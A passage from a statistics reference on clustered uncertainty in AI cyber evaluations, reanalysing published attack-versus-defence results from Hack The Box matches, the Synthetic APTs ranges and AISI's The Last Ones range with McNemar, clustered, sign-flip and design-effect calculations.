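| Standard error, in points | 13.5 | 15.6 | 9.4 | 5.5 | 22.6 |

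Both rivals beat the original agent by 20 points on average. P tends to do worse against the same teams as the original agent does, so the standard error of its lead is only 5.5 points. With the t multiplier for five teams, the 95% interval for the lead is 5 to 35 points. If P had achieved the same rates against five other teams, the covariance would be zero and the standard error would be √(13.5² + 15.6²), or 20.6 points. A naive calculation for two sets of 100 independent runs gives a standard error of 6.9 points, which is also larger than 5.5. Ignoring the teams would therefore make the laboratory less sure of P's lead than it should be.

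Q does well against the teams that beat the original agent and badly against the others, so the covariance between the two agents' success rates is negative. This gives Q's lead a standard error of 22.6 points, larger than if Q had faced different teams, and an interval from −43 to +83 points. The naive calculation still gives a standard error of 6.9 points, which would make Q's lead look highly significant.

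What matters for a comparison is therefore how much the gap between the agents varies from team to team. Let D be the variance of the true gap across teams, and let L₁ and L₂ be the variance due to luck in a single run by each agent. With m runs per agent against each of G teams,

variance of the average gap = [D + (L₁ + L₂)/m] / G

If the true gap is the same for every team, D is zero and more runs against the same teams keep making the comparison more precise. If D is large, extra runs soon stop helping, as they do for a single rate. With P, chance alone would give the five gaps a standard deviation of about 12 points, which matches their actual standard deviation, so there is no sign that the true gap varies.

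Medical researchers know both effects from trials that recruit patients in several hospitals. Vierron and Giraudeau (2009), in *Design effect in multicenter studies*, combine them in one formula:

design effect = 1 + (S − 1)ρ

S measures how unevenly the two treatments are spread over the hospitals. If every hospital gives both treatments in the same proportions, S is 0 and the design effect is 1 − ρ, so clustering improves precision. If each hospital gives only one treatment, S is roughly the number of patients per hospital, and the design effect is the usual 1 + (m − 1)ρ. For a ρ of 0.32, as in the original agent's results, the design effect would be 0.68 if both agents attack every team equally often, and 7.1 if they attack separate sets of teams, 20 times per team. But the formula assumes that each hospital shifts the results of both treatments by the same amount, so that D is zero.

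Wrongly assuming this can cause large errors. Aarts, Dolan and colleagues (2015), in *Multilevel analysis quantifies variation in the experimental effect*, simulated neuroscience experiments in which each animal supplied both treated and untreated cells. The treatment had no effect on average, but it raised the measurements in some animals and lowered them in others. A test that treated every cell as independent found an effect in about 20% to 50% of experiments, instead of the intended 5%. Small variation in the effect between animals was enough to reach 20%. A paired t-test on each animal's averages kept the error rate at 5%. When only the animals' general level varied, the test that treated cells as independent missed real effects more often.

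Clustering can change the standard error greatly even when the ρ of the outcomes is tiny. In a simulation in their 2017 working paper, Abadie and colleagues drew about 100,000 people from 100 clusters, with a treatment that raised the outcome by 1 in half of the clusters and lowered it by 1 in the rest. The leftover variation in outcomes had a ρ of only 0.001, yet the clustered standard error was 25 times the unclustered one. The unclustered error was correct in this simulation, but only because the sample included people from every cluster in the population.

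Both agents must also have faced the same opponents. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) warns that two test items with the same label aren't necessarily equivalent, and that subtracting one system's score from the other's removes shared difficulty only if both systems received the same item.

### The published experiment

*Cybersecurity AI* compared attack with defence in 23 matches on Hack The Box, an online platform where people practise breaking into deliberately vulnerable machines. In each match, two AI teams received identical copies of one machine and had 15 minutes. Each team ran two agents at once, one to break into the opponent's copy and one to find and patch weaknesses in its own. Every agent ran on Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4. The 23 matches gave 46 team deployments, one per team per match.

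The attacking agents gained initial access in 13 of the 46 deployments (28%), meaning they could log in to the opponent's machine or run commands on it. The defending agents patched at least one weakness in 25 (54%). The researchers compared the rates with Fisher's exact test, which gave a p-value of 0.0193. This is the probability of a gap at least this large if the 38 successes had been randomly distributed among 92 independent outcomes.

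The researchers knew that their data were paired, and they chose their analysis before collecting any. They called the independence assumption "more conservative" because they believed a proper paired analysis could only strengthen any significant result. Their paper lists the outcome of every match, so anyone can check this. The figures in the rest of this section are this reference's own calculations from that list, unless *Cybersecurity AI* is named as the source.

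### Pairing each team's attack with its defence

Counting the list reproduces the published totals of 13 and 25. It also shows how often the two successes coincided:

| | Patched its own machine | Did not patch | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gained access to the opponent's machine | 8 | 5 | 13 |
| Did not gain access | 17 | 16 | 33 |
| Total | 25 | 21 | 46 |

The standard test for paired yes-or-no outcomes is McNemar's test, which uses only the pairs in which the outcomes differ. Here 17 teams patched without gaining access and 5 gained access without patching. If the two successes were equally likely, which group each of these 22 teams fell into would be like a fair coin toss. The chance of 5 or fewer heads in 22 tosses is 35,443 / 4,194,304, and doubling it to allow for a difference in either direction gives a p-value of 0.017.

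So the researchers' claim is correct for this kind of pairing, because 0.017 is smaller than 0.0193. Their claim looks stronger still with the mid-p version of the test, which counts only half the probability of the observed result and gives 0.011 here. Fagerland, Lydersen and Laake (2013), in *The McNemar test for binary matched-pairs data*, recommend this version over the exact one, which they found needlessly cautious. The mid-p version never exceeded the intended 5% error rate in the 9,595 scenarios they examined.

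But pairing accounts for almost none of that improvement. The correlation between a team's attack and its defence is only 0.09, and pairing lowers the standard error of the 26-point gap only from 9.9 to 9.5 points. The ordinary approximate tests, used instead of exact ones, give a p-value of 0.011 whether or not they pair the outcomes. Pairing each attack with the defence of the machine it targeted also gives 17 pairs with only a patch and 5 with only an intrusion, so the p-value is the same as when pairing by team.

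### Matches as clusters

McNemar's test still treats the 46 teams as independent, although the two teams in a match faced copies of the same machine. They also competed against each other, so one team's patch could prevent the other's intrusion.

The two teams' patching results differed in 7 of the 23 matches. Independent teams with a 54% success rate would have differed in about 11.4. The intraclass correlation is 1 minus the ratio of these numbers:

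ρ = 1 − 7/11.4 = 0.39

For initial access, the two teams had different outcomes in 5 matches, compared with 9.3 expected if their outcomes were independent, so ρ is 0.46. With two teams per match, the design effect is 1.39 for patching and 1.46 for access. The 46 deployments therefore give about as much information as 33 independent trials for patching and 31 for access.

For the comparison, the calculation needs only the gap in each match, which is the number of teams that gained access minus the number that patched:

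| Gap in the match | Matches |
|---|---|
| +1 | 4 |
| 0 | 9 |
| −1 | 4 |
| −2 | 6 |

The gaps add up to −12, an average of −0.52 per match or −26 percentage points per deployment. Miller applies the same clustered formula to such gaps as to a single rate. The squared deviations of the 23 gaps from their average add up to 25.74. Dividing by 46² and multiplying by the 23/22 correction gives a variance of 0.0127 and a standard error of 11.3 points. With 22 degrees of freedom, the 95% interval is −49 to −3 points and the p-value is 0.030.

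The variance of the gap shows why pairing doesn't rescue the comparison. In squared percentage points, it is 98 if all 92 outcomes are independent. Allowing for the similarity between the two teams in a match raises it to 139. The covariance between access and patching then reduces it only to 122, because matches with many intrusions were only slightly more likely to have many patches. (These three figures leave out the 23/22 correction.)

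A sign-flip test, which here swaps the labels "access" and "patch" for a whole match at a time, gives a weaker result. Swapping the labels doesn't change the 9 matches with no gap, so only the other 14 matter, which gives 2¹⁴ = 16,384 patterns. In 800 of them the total gap is 12 or more in either direction, so the p-value is 0.049.

Some evaluations of coding agents use the same method. *DreamBench-SWE* (2026), which tests whether agents remember lessons from earlier sessions, ran each of its 60 test problems three times. Its exact test swaps labels for whole problems, so it does not count the three runs as independent. The paper reports a pooled analysis only as a check. *When Does Restricting a Coding Agent to execute_code Help?* (2026) also averages three runs per task before subtracting one condition from the other, and bases its standard error on the differences between tasks.

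### Machines as clusters

Some matches used the same machine. *Cybersecurity AI* reports 20 unique machine configurations, three of them repeated, but its list of matches has only 19 distinct names. Juggler, Circus, Opera and Illogical each appear twice. These four machines account for the whole gap between attack and defence:

| Machines | Team deployments | Initial access | Patched |
|---|---|---|---|
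| 15 machines used once | 30 | 11 | 11 |
| 4 machines used twice | 16 | 2 | 14 |
| All 19 machines | 46 | 13 | 25 |

On the other 15 machines, the agents broke in exactly as often as they patched, so the result depends heavily on a few machines, each of which counts twice. This does not mean the true gap is zero, because nobody planned to split the data this way, and any four machines might be unusually easy to defend.

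The agents might have done better at a machine's second appearance, since people sometimes guided them and could have remembered the machine. The list shows no such improvement in patching, where 7 of 8 deployments succeeded in both the first and the second matches on these four machines. Intrusions fell from 2 to 0, a change too small to interpret.

Treating each machine as a cluster raises the standard error of the gap to 13.3 points. With 18 degrees of freedom, the interval runs from −54 to +2 points and the p-value is 0.065. The covariance between the two rates is now slightly negative, so sharing machines did not make the comparison more precise. On Circus and Illogical, for example, all eight deployments patched and none gained access. This is unsurprising, since a successful patch can stop an intrusion.

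The sign-flip test by machine gives a p-value of 0.13. Eight machines have no gap, and 276 of the 2,048 possible sign patterns for the other 11 produce a total gap of at least 12. This test and the t-test disagree partly because the machines used twice carry more weight. A laboratory can instead average the machines' gaps with equal weight, as it would for defender teams with unequal numbers of runs. The gap then shrinks from 26 to 16 points, with an interval from −40 to +9 and a p-value of 0.19.

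Medical researchers use an adjusted McNemar test for clustered pairs like these. *Reliability of Family Proxy Data for Studies of Malignant Mesothelioma* applies a version by Durkalski and colleagues to compare patients' answers with their relatives' answers, where each patient and relative answered several questions. The test divides each cluster's gap by its number of pairs and adds up the results. The square of that total, divided by the sum of the squared results, is a chi-square statistic. On the Hack The Box data, the statistic is 4.5 (p = 0.034) with matches as clusters and 1.76 (p = 0.19) with machines as clusters.

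These are the results side by side, with negative gaps favouring defence:

| Treatment of the data | Gap, in points | Standard error | 95% interval | p-value | Sign-flip p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent outcomes (published test) | −26 | 9.9 | −45 to −7 | 0.019 | – |
| Paired within each team | −26 | 9.5 | −45 to −7 | 0.017 | – |
| Clustered by match | −26 | 11.3 | −49 to −3 | 0.030 | 0.049 |
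| Clustered by machine | −26 | 13.3 | −54 to +2 | 0.065 | 0.13 |
| Each machine weighted equally | −16 | 11.7 | −40 to +9 | 0.19 | – |

The discrepancy between 19 and 20 machines has a small effect. If one of the repeated names covered two configurations, there would be 20 clusters, and the p-value would be 0.066 if that name was Juggler, 0.059 if it was Opera and 0.049 if it was Circus or Illogical. Whether the p-value is above or below 0.05 therefore depends on a detail missing from the list, which is a good reason not to give that threshold much weight.

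Sharing an environment doesn't always matter this much. *OpenGameEval* (2026) tested 13 models on 84 programming tasks that shared 11 game environments. Its researchers clustered the results by environment and found that ρ averaged about zero and the standard errors of the overall success rates were only 1.06 times as large on average. An evaluator can't assume a similar result for attacks, because a single weakness in a machine may decide the outcome for every team that attacks it.

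### Which clusters the claim requires

Whether to cluster by match or by machine depends on which machines the claim is about. Hack The Box picked each match's machine at random from its pool, and the repeats show that a machine could be drawn again. If the draws were independent, each match is a separate sample from the pool even when two matches use the same machine, so the match is the right cluster for a claim about the average machine in that pool. With that clustering, defence's lead is significant at the 5% level, though only just in the sign-flip test.

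*Cybersecurity AI* addresses a broader question, whether AI systems are better at attacking or at defending. For that question, the machines in the pool are a sample of the machines an agent might meet. Two matches on Circus are then two observations of one machine, so the laboratory has to cluster by machine. The published result is then no longer significant at the 5% level in any of the calculations that use the 19 names.

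The researchers were therefore right that ignoring the pairing within a team was conservative, but wrong that assuming independence was conservative overall. Fisher's test ignores two kinds of similarity. Similarity between a team's attack and its defence makes the estimated gap more precise if it is positive. Similarity between deployments in the same match or on the same machine makes the estimate less precise, unless the covariance cancels this effect. In these data the first was tiny and the second was large. Their paper mentions mixed-effects models, which can allow for shared matches and machines, as an alternative. Running one would have been a better check than arguing that it could only help.

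### What the recalculation can't settle

This does not show that the agents attack and defend equally well. Even with machines as clusters, the data fit a 54-point lead for patching as well as a 2-point lead for access. Patching was still more common in the best estimate, by 16 or 26 points depending on how the repeated machines are counted. With 19 machines and a standard error of 13.3 points, the experiment had at least an 80% chance of detecting a gap only if the gap was about 39 points or more. A true gap of 26 points would usually have gone undetected.

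For its other main result, *Cybersecurity AI* counted a defence as successful only if the team patched a weakness and kept its services fully available. Success fell to 11 of 46 deployments (24%), which was not significantly different from the rate of initial access (28%). The paper describes the two roles as near parity under these conditions. But its interval for the difference runs from 14 points in favour of defence to 22 points in favour of attack. Clustering by match widens this to 19 and 28 points, and clustering by machine widens it to 23 and 31, so the data are weak evidence of parity.

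All the matches used one model, one version of the software that controlled it and only Linux machines, so no choice of cluster gives an interval for AI systems in general. The researchers acknowledge that the results may not carry over to other models.

For a claim about that model alone, more machines would help. An evaluator would need roughly 40 machines for an 80% chance of detecting a true gap of 26 points, if machines vary as much as these did. The researchers could not have added more machines on the same platform, because Hack The Box discontinued these matches in June 2025.

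## What can be said with one defender team or one range

The Hack The Box matches covered 19 machines, enough to measure how much results vary between machines. Many evaluators have only one defender team or range. They can estimate how often the agent beats that team or range, but not how much the result might differ with another.

### Why more runs don't help

Suppose an agent beats one team in 6 of 10 runs. More runs would measure that team's rate more precisely, and after thousands of them the laboratory might be sure it is 60%. But the 60% is the sum of two unknown numbers:

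60% = average for all teams + this team's distance from that average

The average attack success rate across teams could be 55%, if this team is slightly easier to beat than most, or 20%, if it is unusually weak. More runs against this team cannot distinguish between these explanations. Estimating how far teams typically fall from the average requires data from other teams.

The standard error formula used for five teams is undefined for one team. The team's rate equals the average, so the numerator is zero, and the denominator, G(G − 1), is also zero when G is 1.

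Miller's clustered formula, which lacks the correction for few clusters, gives a more dangerous answer, because its standard error is zero for any result against a single team. For 6 successes in 10 runs, the naive variance is 0.024. In the formula's sum over pairs of runs, the pairs of successes add 4.8, the pairs of failures add 4.32 and the mixed pairs subtract 11.52, which leaves −2.4. Dividing by 10² gives −0.024, which exactly cancels the naive variance. A laboratory that labels all its runs with one team's name and calculates the standard error this way could therefore appear to have a perfectly precise estimate.

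With only one team, a Bayesian model's allowance for differences between teams comes almost entirely from the prior. The resulting interval looks sensible but mostly reflects what the laboratory assumed.

### Twenty runs on two ranges

*Synthetic APTs* shows how strong a result can look when it comes from one range of each kind. Opus 4.6 attacked two ranges, one modelling a company network and the other a military intelligence scenario, under each of five hacking-group profiles. Each profile attacked each range twice, once against Opus 4.6 and once against alias2-mini, a much smaller model that the robotics security company Alias Robotics built to run on a customer's own hardware. The defender had a 30-minute head start, and the attacker then had about five and a half hours.

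These are the numbers of machines the attacker took over in the 20 runs:

| Attacker profile | Enterprise range, Opus 4.6 defending | Enterprise range, alias2-mini defending | Military range, Opus 4.6 defending | Military range, alias2-mini defending |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| APT28 | 6 | 12 | 0 | 0 |
| APT29 | 3 | 6 | 0 | 0 |
| APT41 | 4 | 11 | 0 | 0 |
| APT44 | 2 | 10 | 0 | 2 |
| Lazarus | 8 | 10 | 0 | 0 |

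The researchers counted all 10 runs on the enterprise range as compromises and none of the 10 on the military range. The tests and limits below are this reference's own calculations from these results. If the 10 compromises were distributed at random among the 20 runs, all of them would fall on the same range in 2 of the 184,756 possible arrangements, so Fisher's exact test gives a p-value of about 0.00001.

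The split depends slightly on how the researchers classified two runs. They counted a run as a compromise if the attacker gained control of the whole domain (the system that manages a network's accounts) or took over at least three machines, and as a successful defence if the attacker took over at most one. In two runs the attacker took over two machines but not the domain, so neither definition applied. The researchers counted the one on the enterprise range as a compromise. They counted the one on the military range as a "marginal defense" because the attacker got through only after the defender's session had ended. Counting both as compromises gives 10 against 1, and counting both as defences gives 9 against 0. The p-value is about 0.0001 in either case.

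The p-value is good evidence that the agent does much better on this enterprise range than on this military one. But for a claim about enterprise and military networks in general, the independent unit is the range, and the researchers had only one range of each type. A test that shuffles whole ranges has only two possible arrangements, and the gap is equally large in both, so its p-value is 1.

All runs on the same range had the same outcome, so the intraclass correlation ρ is 1 and the 20 runs are equivalent to two independent trials. Two ranges are far too few to estimate ρ reliably, especially since the researchers chose them to be different kinds of scenario.

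### Whether topology explains the result

*Synthetic APTs* states that network topology, meaning how the parts of a network connect, was the "sole determinant" of who won, though elsewhere it uses the weaker phrase "dominant factor". The researchers compared topology with the attacker's profile and the defender's model, neither of which changed the winner on either range. But they changed topology only by switching between two ranges that also differed in other ways. The table draws on this work and the same group's earlier *Dynamic Cyber Ranges*, which used the same two ranges.

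| | Enterprise range | Military range |
|---|---|---|
| Machines | About 20 | About 15 |
| Organisations | One technology company | A healthcare provider and a government agency, with separate accounts and firewalls |
| Internal barriers | Few | Isolated segments behind gateways |
| Passwords | Preset passwords on network equipment and monitoring tools, some reused | Strong passwords and login limits on the outer servers, some default passwords further in |
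| Time an attacker needed with no defender | 4 hours 11 minutes | About 48 hours over several sessions |

The passwords are a serious rival explanation. *Synthetic APTs* calls changing the preset passwords before the attack "the decisive factor", which is hard to reconcile with topology being the only decisive factor. On the enterprise range, the attacker did worst when the defender had changed all 18 domain passwords in advance, taking over only the two firewalls. It did much better against alias2-mini, which usually left the preset passwords on the security tools unchanged. *Dynamic Cyber Ranges* also credits strong passwords and login limits for one of its military results, in which alias2-mini had put its firewall rules on the wrong machine.

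The time limit may also have mattered. The attacker needed about 48 hours to take over an undefended military range but had only five and a half hours against a defended one. In its first undefended session there, which lasted just over four hours, it took over only 3 of 15 machines, all firewalls. The researchers argue that longer runs would have changed nothing, because their attackers had run out of options and were repeating themselves well before the end. This is plausible, but they did not test longer runs.

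On another network in *Dynamic Cyber Ranges*, a simulated enterprise network of 30 machines, the outcome depended on the defence while the topology stayed the same. The attacker captured 20 of 30 flags (files that prove access) with no defender, and between 18 and 21 with a defender agent on only one machine. It captured none with an agent on every machine or with one agent controlling them all. However, those two defences cut every server off from the network, which few companies could tolerate, and the sessions lasted only an hour.

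*Synthetic APTs* says that its results independently confirm the earlier finding that topology is a barrier, but that finding came from the same two ranges. If an unusual feature of the military range kept attackers out, it was present both times. Repeating the experiment shows that the result is reproducible on those ranges, and showing more would require a third range. *Dynamic Cyber Ranges* acknowledges that having two scenarios limits how far its findings generalise. *Synthetic APTs* lists its single attacker model and single software framework among its limitations, but not its single range of each kind.

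The researchers could separate the effect of topology from that of passwords without building another range. They would give the enterprise network strong passwords and the military network preset ones, then repeat the runs. If the attacker still won every run on the enterprise network and lost every run on the military network, passwords would be a much weaker explanation. The claim would still rest on two layouts, but the evidence would at least concern topology rather than every difference between the ranges.

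### What the twenty runs do support

The runs support fairly precise claims about the two ranges themselves. If the agent had the same chance p of succeeding in every run on the military range, it would fail 10 times in a row with probability (1 − p)¹⁰. Setting this to 5% and solving for p gives the upper limit of a one-sided 95% interval:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/10) = 0.26

If its success rate were above 26%, the agent would succeed at least once in 10 runs more than 95% of the time. For n failures in n runs, the 95% upper limit on the success rate is 1 − 0.05^(1/n), which is close to 3/n when n is large. After 100 failures in 100 runs, the limit would be about 3%. By the same reasoning, 10 successes in 10 runs on the enterprise range give a 95% lower limit of about 74%.

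The 10 runs on the military range had different attacker profiles and two defender models, so their chances of success probably differed. The limit still holds for the average chance, because unequal chances make 10 failures less likely than equal chances with the same average. But it requires independent runs, and it depends on how the researchers classified them. If the military run in which two machines were lost counts as a success, the limit rises to 39%.

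The 26% applies to another run on the same range under the same conditions. A limit on the agent's average success rate across military networks depends on how much those networks differ, and the data provide no estimate of that. The evaluator has to assume a value of ρ. This table uses the beta distribution from the earlier Bayesian model to describe how success rates vary between ranges:

| Assumed ρ between ranges | Upper limit on the average success rate after 0 of 10 |
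|---|---|
| 0 | 26% |
| 0.1 | 37% |
| 0.3 | 56% |
| 0.5 | 75% |
| 1 | 95% |

If ρ is 1, the 10 failures count as a single failure, which rules out almost nothing.

The 20 runs also contain evidence about the defenders that the researchers' win-or-lose outcome doesn't capture. On the enterprise range, Opus 4.6 lost fewer machines than alias2-mini against each of the five attacker profiles, averaging 4.6 compared with 9.8. A sign test on the five pairs gives a p-value of 0.0625, the lowest possible with five pairs, as it was with five defender teams. A paired t-test, which also uses the sizes of the gaps but assumes they are normally distributed, gives a p-value of about 0.01 and an interval of 2 to 8 machines for the average gap.

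The comparison between Opus 4.6 and alias2-mini is sound because both models defended the same network against the same five profiles. But a general claim that larger models defend better would have the single-cluster problem again, because there was only one model of each size. *Dynamic Cyber Ranges* may also have favoured Opus 4.6 by accident, because the researchers wrote and tested the defender's instructions with that model and did not adapt them for alias2-mini.

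Comparing single runs is much riskier. *Dynamic Cyber Ranges* reports a 45% cut in compromised machines on the enterprise range, from 11 without a defender to 6 with one. The 11 came from the attacker's better session of two without a defender. In the other, the attacker took over 6 machines, the same number as against the defender, although crashed workstations had held it back. The researchers themselves say that differences between runs call for statistical evaluation rather than single runs.

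### Advice from medical trials

Medical researchers face the same problem when they give a treatment to everyone in one hospital and compare them with patients in another. According to *Pitfalls of and Controversies in Cluster Randomization Trials* (Donner and Klar, 2004), it is well known that standard statistical procedures become invalid when researchers randomise clusters but draw conclusions about individuals. Researchers can use clustered methods instead if each group has several clusters, but they have no valid alternative if each group has only one.

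In *Consort 2010 statement*, the reporting guidelines for such trials, Campbell, Piaggio and colleagues (2012) advise against having one cluster per arm because the effect of the treatment is then completely confounded with the effect of the cluster, so the data cannot separate the two. They cite a recommended minimum of four clusters per arm.

*Only one cluster per condition is an invalid design* (Jamshidi-Naeini, Golzarri-Arroyo et al., 2023) applied this rule to a Thai trial of a therapy for older adults with depression. The trial had 41 participants in each of two hospitals, only one of which offered the therapy. Comparing two groups of clusters leaves n₁ + n₂ − 2 degrees of freedom, where n₁ and n₂ are the numbers of clusters in each group, so this trial had 1 + 1 − 2 = 0. The paper recommended calling the trial quasi-experimental and reading its results as associations rather than evidence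 of cause. A similar commentary, *Impact of resistance training intensity on body composition and nutritional intake* (2025), called this design a "fatal flaw" and asked for a correction, or a retraction and replacement.

By the same count, the comparison of topologies in *Synthetic APTs* has no degrees of freedom either. The experiment is still worth publishing if the result is reported as an association between winning and the range, with topology as one possible explanation.

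The minimum of four clusters per arm is based on tests that shuffle whole ranges between the two groups. With three ranges of each type, there are 20 ways to divide the six ranges into two groups of three, so the smallest possible two-sided p-value is 2/20, or 0.10. With four of each type, there are 70 ways, and the smallest p-value is 0.029. *Randomised and non-randomised studies* (2017) also states that a trial with fewer than four clusters per arm can't produce a p-value below 0.05. That is too strict for a t-test on the cluster averages, which can go below 0.05 with three per arm if the averages are normally distributed.

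Four is also only a minimum. *Frequently Asked Questions (FAQs)*, guidance for researchers from the US National Institutes of Health, warns that a trial with four clusters per condition may be badly underpowered. It says trials often need 8 to 12, even with the small values of ρ usual in medicine (0.01 to 0.05).

NIH's guidance also covers trials in which one therapist treats everyone, which some researchers do to keep the treatment the same. NIH points out that a charismatic therapist could produce good results with a useless treatment, and recommends using several therapists. Similarly, if an evaluation uses only one defender team, an excellent team could make a useless detection tool look good.

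One team is enough to measure a tool's effect on that team, as long as the periods with the tool are chosen at random. NIH describes trials that randomly assign weeks or months within a clinic to one treatment or the other. Each time block then counts as a cluster, so the number of blocks matters rather than the number of clinics. A laboratory could pick 5 of 10 weeks at random, switch on the tool only in those weeks and attack the team twice every week. There are 252 ways to pick the weeks, so a two-sided permutation test can give a p-value as low as 2/252, or 0.008. Alternating weeks is not random assignment, and Campbell and colleagues criticise a trial that alternated months and called this randomisation. The laboratory would also have to assume that what the team learns with the tool doesn't carry over into weeks without it.

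### Reporting a result from a single team

A laboratory that tested one team can legitimately limit its claim to that team if the title and summary are limited in the same way. *Synthetic APTs* could report that Opus 4.6 took over at least two machines in all 10 runs on one enterprise range, and no machines in 9 of 10 runs on one military range. This claim requires no assumption about other networks, and it includes the number of ranges.

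If readers need some idea of how the result might generalise, the laboratory can calculate the uncertainty under several assumed values of ρ. As in the design-effect calculation, the variance for one team with m runs is p(1 − p)[ρ + (1 − ρ)/m]. For an agent that succeeded 60% of the time, the standard errors in percentage points are:

| Assumed ρ between teams | 10 runs | 100 runs | Unlimited runs |
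|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 15 | 5 | 0 |
| 0.1 | 21 | 16 | 15 |
| 0.3 | 30 | 27 | 27 |
| 0.5 | 36 | 35 | 35 |

If the correlation between runs against the same team (ρ) is 0.3, the standard error for 10 runs is 30 percentage points, twice what it would be if the runs were independent, and more runs can't reduce it below 27. With 10 runs and a 60% success rate, an interval of 1.96 standard errors either side covers nearly the whole range from 0% to 100%. Even if ρ is 0.1, unlimited runs against one team are only as informative as 10 independent trials.

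The laboratory should publish the whole table rather than only the row it finds most plausible, because choosing a ρ near zero gives nearly the same interval as the naive analysis. It would have to justify its range of ρ using other studies that tested several defender teams, since values from medicine are probably too low for attacks.

The remaining option is to test more teams. This table assumes an average success rate of 60% for the agent, a ρ of 0.3, and 10 runs against each team. The last column shows roughly how far a t interval calculated from the team rates extends on each side of the estimate.

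| Teams | Standard error, in points | t multiplier | Margin either side, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30 | None | None |
| 2 | 21 | 12.7 | Over 100 |
| 3 | 17 | 4.3 | 74 |
| 4 | 15 | 3.2 | 47 |
| 5 | 13 | 2.8 | 37 |

Two teams are therefore too few for a useful interval, but testing a second team is still worthwhile. If the agent beats the first team in 6 of 10 runs and the second in none, the laboratory learns that the first team's 60% predicted other teams' results poorly. Two similar results are less informative, because two teams can easily be alike by chance. Adding a third and fourth team narrows the interval the most.

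## How published AI cyber evaluations report uncertainty

Most published evaluations of AI attackers used at most one defender team, and in the ones compared below, no human team tried to stop the agent. The ADS-24 experiments had human operators, but the attacker was an automated tool called Lore.

AISI has published the most of these evaluations. In its range The Last Ones, a model attempts a 32-step attack on a simulated company network of about 20 machines, which AISI thinks would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. A second range, Cooling Tower, simulates an attack on an industrial control system. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* (April 2026) reported that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to finish The Last Ones, in 3 of 10 attempts. A month later, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported that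 a newer checkpoint (saved version) of the same model finished The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts and Cooling Tower in 3 of 10. AISI also has a suite of narrow tasks that each test a single skill, such as reverse engineering.

Two university-led groups used different designs. Lin, Jones and colleagues (2025), in *Comparing AI Agents to Cybersecurity Professionals in Real-World Penetration Testing*, had ten professionals and several AI agents look for weaknesses in one university's live network of about 8,000 machines. One agent was ARTEMIS, the researchers' own software for directing language models. Liu, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *AGENTCYBERRANGE*, built eight ranges and tested six AI systems three times on each, along with 15 web applications. The table also includes *Dynamic Cyber Ranges*, in which AI agents defended four networks, and AISI's tests on Zero Energy.

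| Evaluation | Runs | Ranges or networks | Defender teams | Interval or band shown | What it covers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AISI, The Last Ones | 10 per recent model, 5 to 15 for some others | 1 | None | Lowest and highest run | Runs on this range |
| AISI, narrow task suite | Repeated runs of each task | No ranges | None | 50% and 95% bands from resampling | Tasks like those in the suite |
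| AISI, Zero Energy | 12 and 11 completed runs for the two Astra models | 1 | None, only automated endpoint protection | Counts of solved runs | This range |
| Lin and colleagues | 1 per agent configuration | 1 live network | None trying to stop the attack | None in the ranking | – |
| Liu and colleagues | 3 per system on each range | 8 ranges and 15 web applications | AI-simulated defender on some ranges | Best and worst of three runs | Runs on these ranges |
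| *Dynamic Cyber Ranges* | Usually 1 per condition | 4 with defenders | AI agents based on two models | None with the results | – |

Only the uncertainty bands for AISI's task suite account for both the choice of test items and chance variation within runs. The p-values, limits and interval widths in the rest of this section are this report's own calculations from the published figures.

### Three of ten against six of ten

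AISI described the newer checkpoint of Mythos Preview as stronger than the old one, but the evidence from The Last Ones alone is weak. The old checkpoint succeeded in 3 of 10 attempts and the new one in 6 of 10. If the 9 successes had been distributed at random among the 20 attempts, a split at least this uneven would occur 37% of the time (Fisher's exact test). The 95% Wilson intervals are 11% to 60% for the old checkpoint and 31% to 83% for the new one. These calculations assume independent runs, the assumption most favourable to AISI's conclusion.

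The laboratory could fix this cheaply. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between true success rates of 30% and 60%, it would need 40 to 50 attempts per checkpoint, depending on the test. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* reports that a full-length run with Opus 4.6 costs about $85. At that price, 40 more attempts would cost about $3,400.

The old checkpoint never finished Cooling Tower and the new one finished it 3 times, which strengthens the case. If the old checkpoint also had 10 attempts, which AISI's post does not state, a test that combines the two ranges gives a p-value of about 0.07. That is decent evidence that the new checkpoint is better on these two ranges, but it doesn't show how much better it would be on a third.

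Mythos Preview was the first model to finish The Last Ones, but it did so in 3 of 10 runs against 0 of 10 for Opus 4.6, a difference with a p-value of 0.21. AISI also reported the average number of steps completed, 22 for Mythos Preview and 16 for Opus 4.6. This is a better measure for comparing models because it distinguishes a run that stalled at step 5 from one that stalled at step 30.

The 32 steps in one run are not 32 independent trials, because an agent that can't steal the first password never gets to try the later steps. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) reuses data from The Last Ones to study how results improve with more computation. It describes the data as "five independent trajectories" and treats each of the range's nine milestones as a separate event when an agent reaches it. The five runs may well be independent trials of attacks on The Last Ones.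 But because they all use the same range, they form only one cluster of evidence about corporate networks, and counting milestones separately does not add another.

### Bands that show the lowest and highest run

AISI plots each model's average progress on The Last Ones against how much computation it used, with shading from the worst run to the best. Liu and colleagues shade their graphs the same way. Both label the shading correctly, but a reader used to scientific graphs could easily mistake it for a confidence interval.

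A confidence interval for an average gets narrower as runs accumulate, but a band from the lowest run to the highest can only widen or stay the same, because a new run may fall outside it. The table gives average widths in standard deviations of a single run, assuming independent, normally distributed results. The last column gives the chance that the band contains the true median, assuming only that runs are independent and there are no ties.

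| Runs | Width of min–max band | Width of 95% interval for the average | Chance the band contains the true median |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1.7 | 4.4 | 75% |
| 5 | 2.3 | 2.3 | 94% |
| 10 | 3.1 | 1.4 | 99.8% |
| 15 | 3.5 | 1.1 | Over 99.9% |

With three runs, as in AgentCyberRange, the band is less than half as wide as the 95% interval, so it makes the results look more certain than they are. The two are equally wide with five runs, and with ten the band is more than twice as wide as the interval.

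This matters most when models have different numbers of runs. AISI ran Opus 4.5 and two other models 15 times up to 10 million tokens (the units of text a model processes), but only 5 times up to 100 million. The band would typically shrink by a third where the number of runs drops, even though the uncertainty in the average doubles. AISI marks that point with a dashed line and gives the numbers in the caption, so a careful reader can allow for it. Plotting each run as a thin line would be better still, and a chart has room for this when there are ten or fewer runs.

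### Resampling tasks as well as runs

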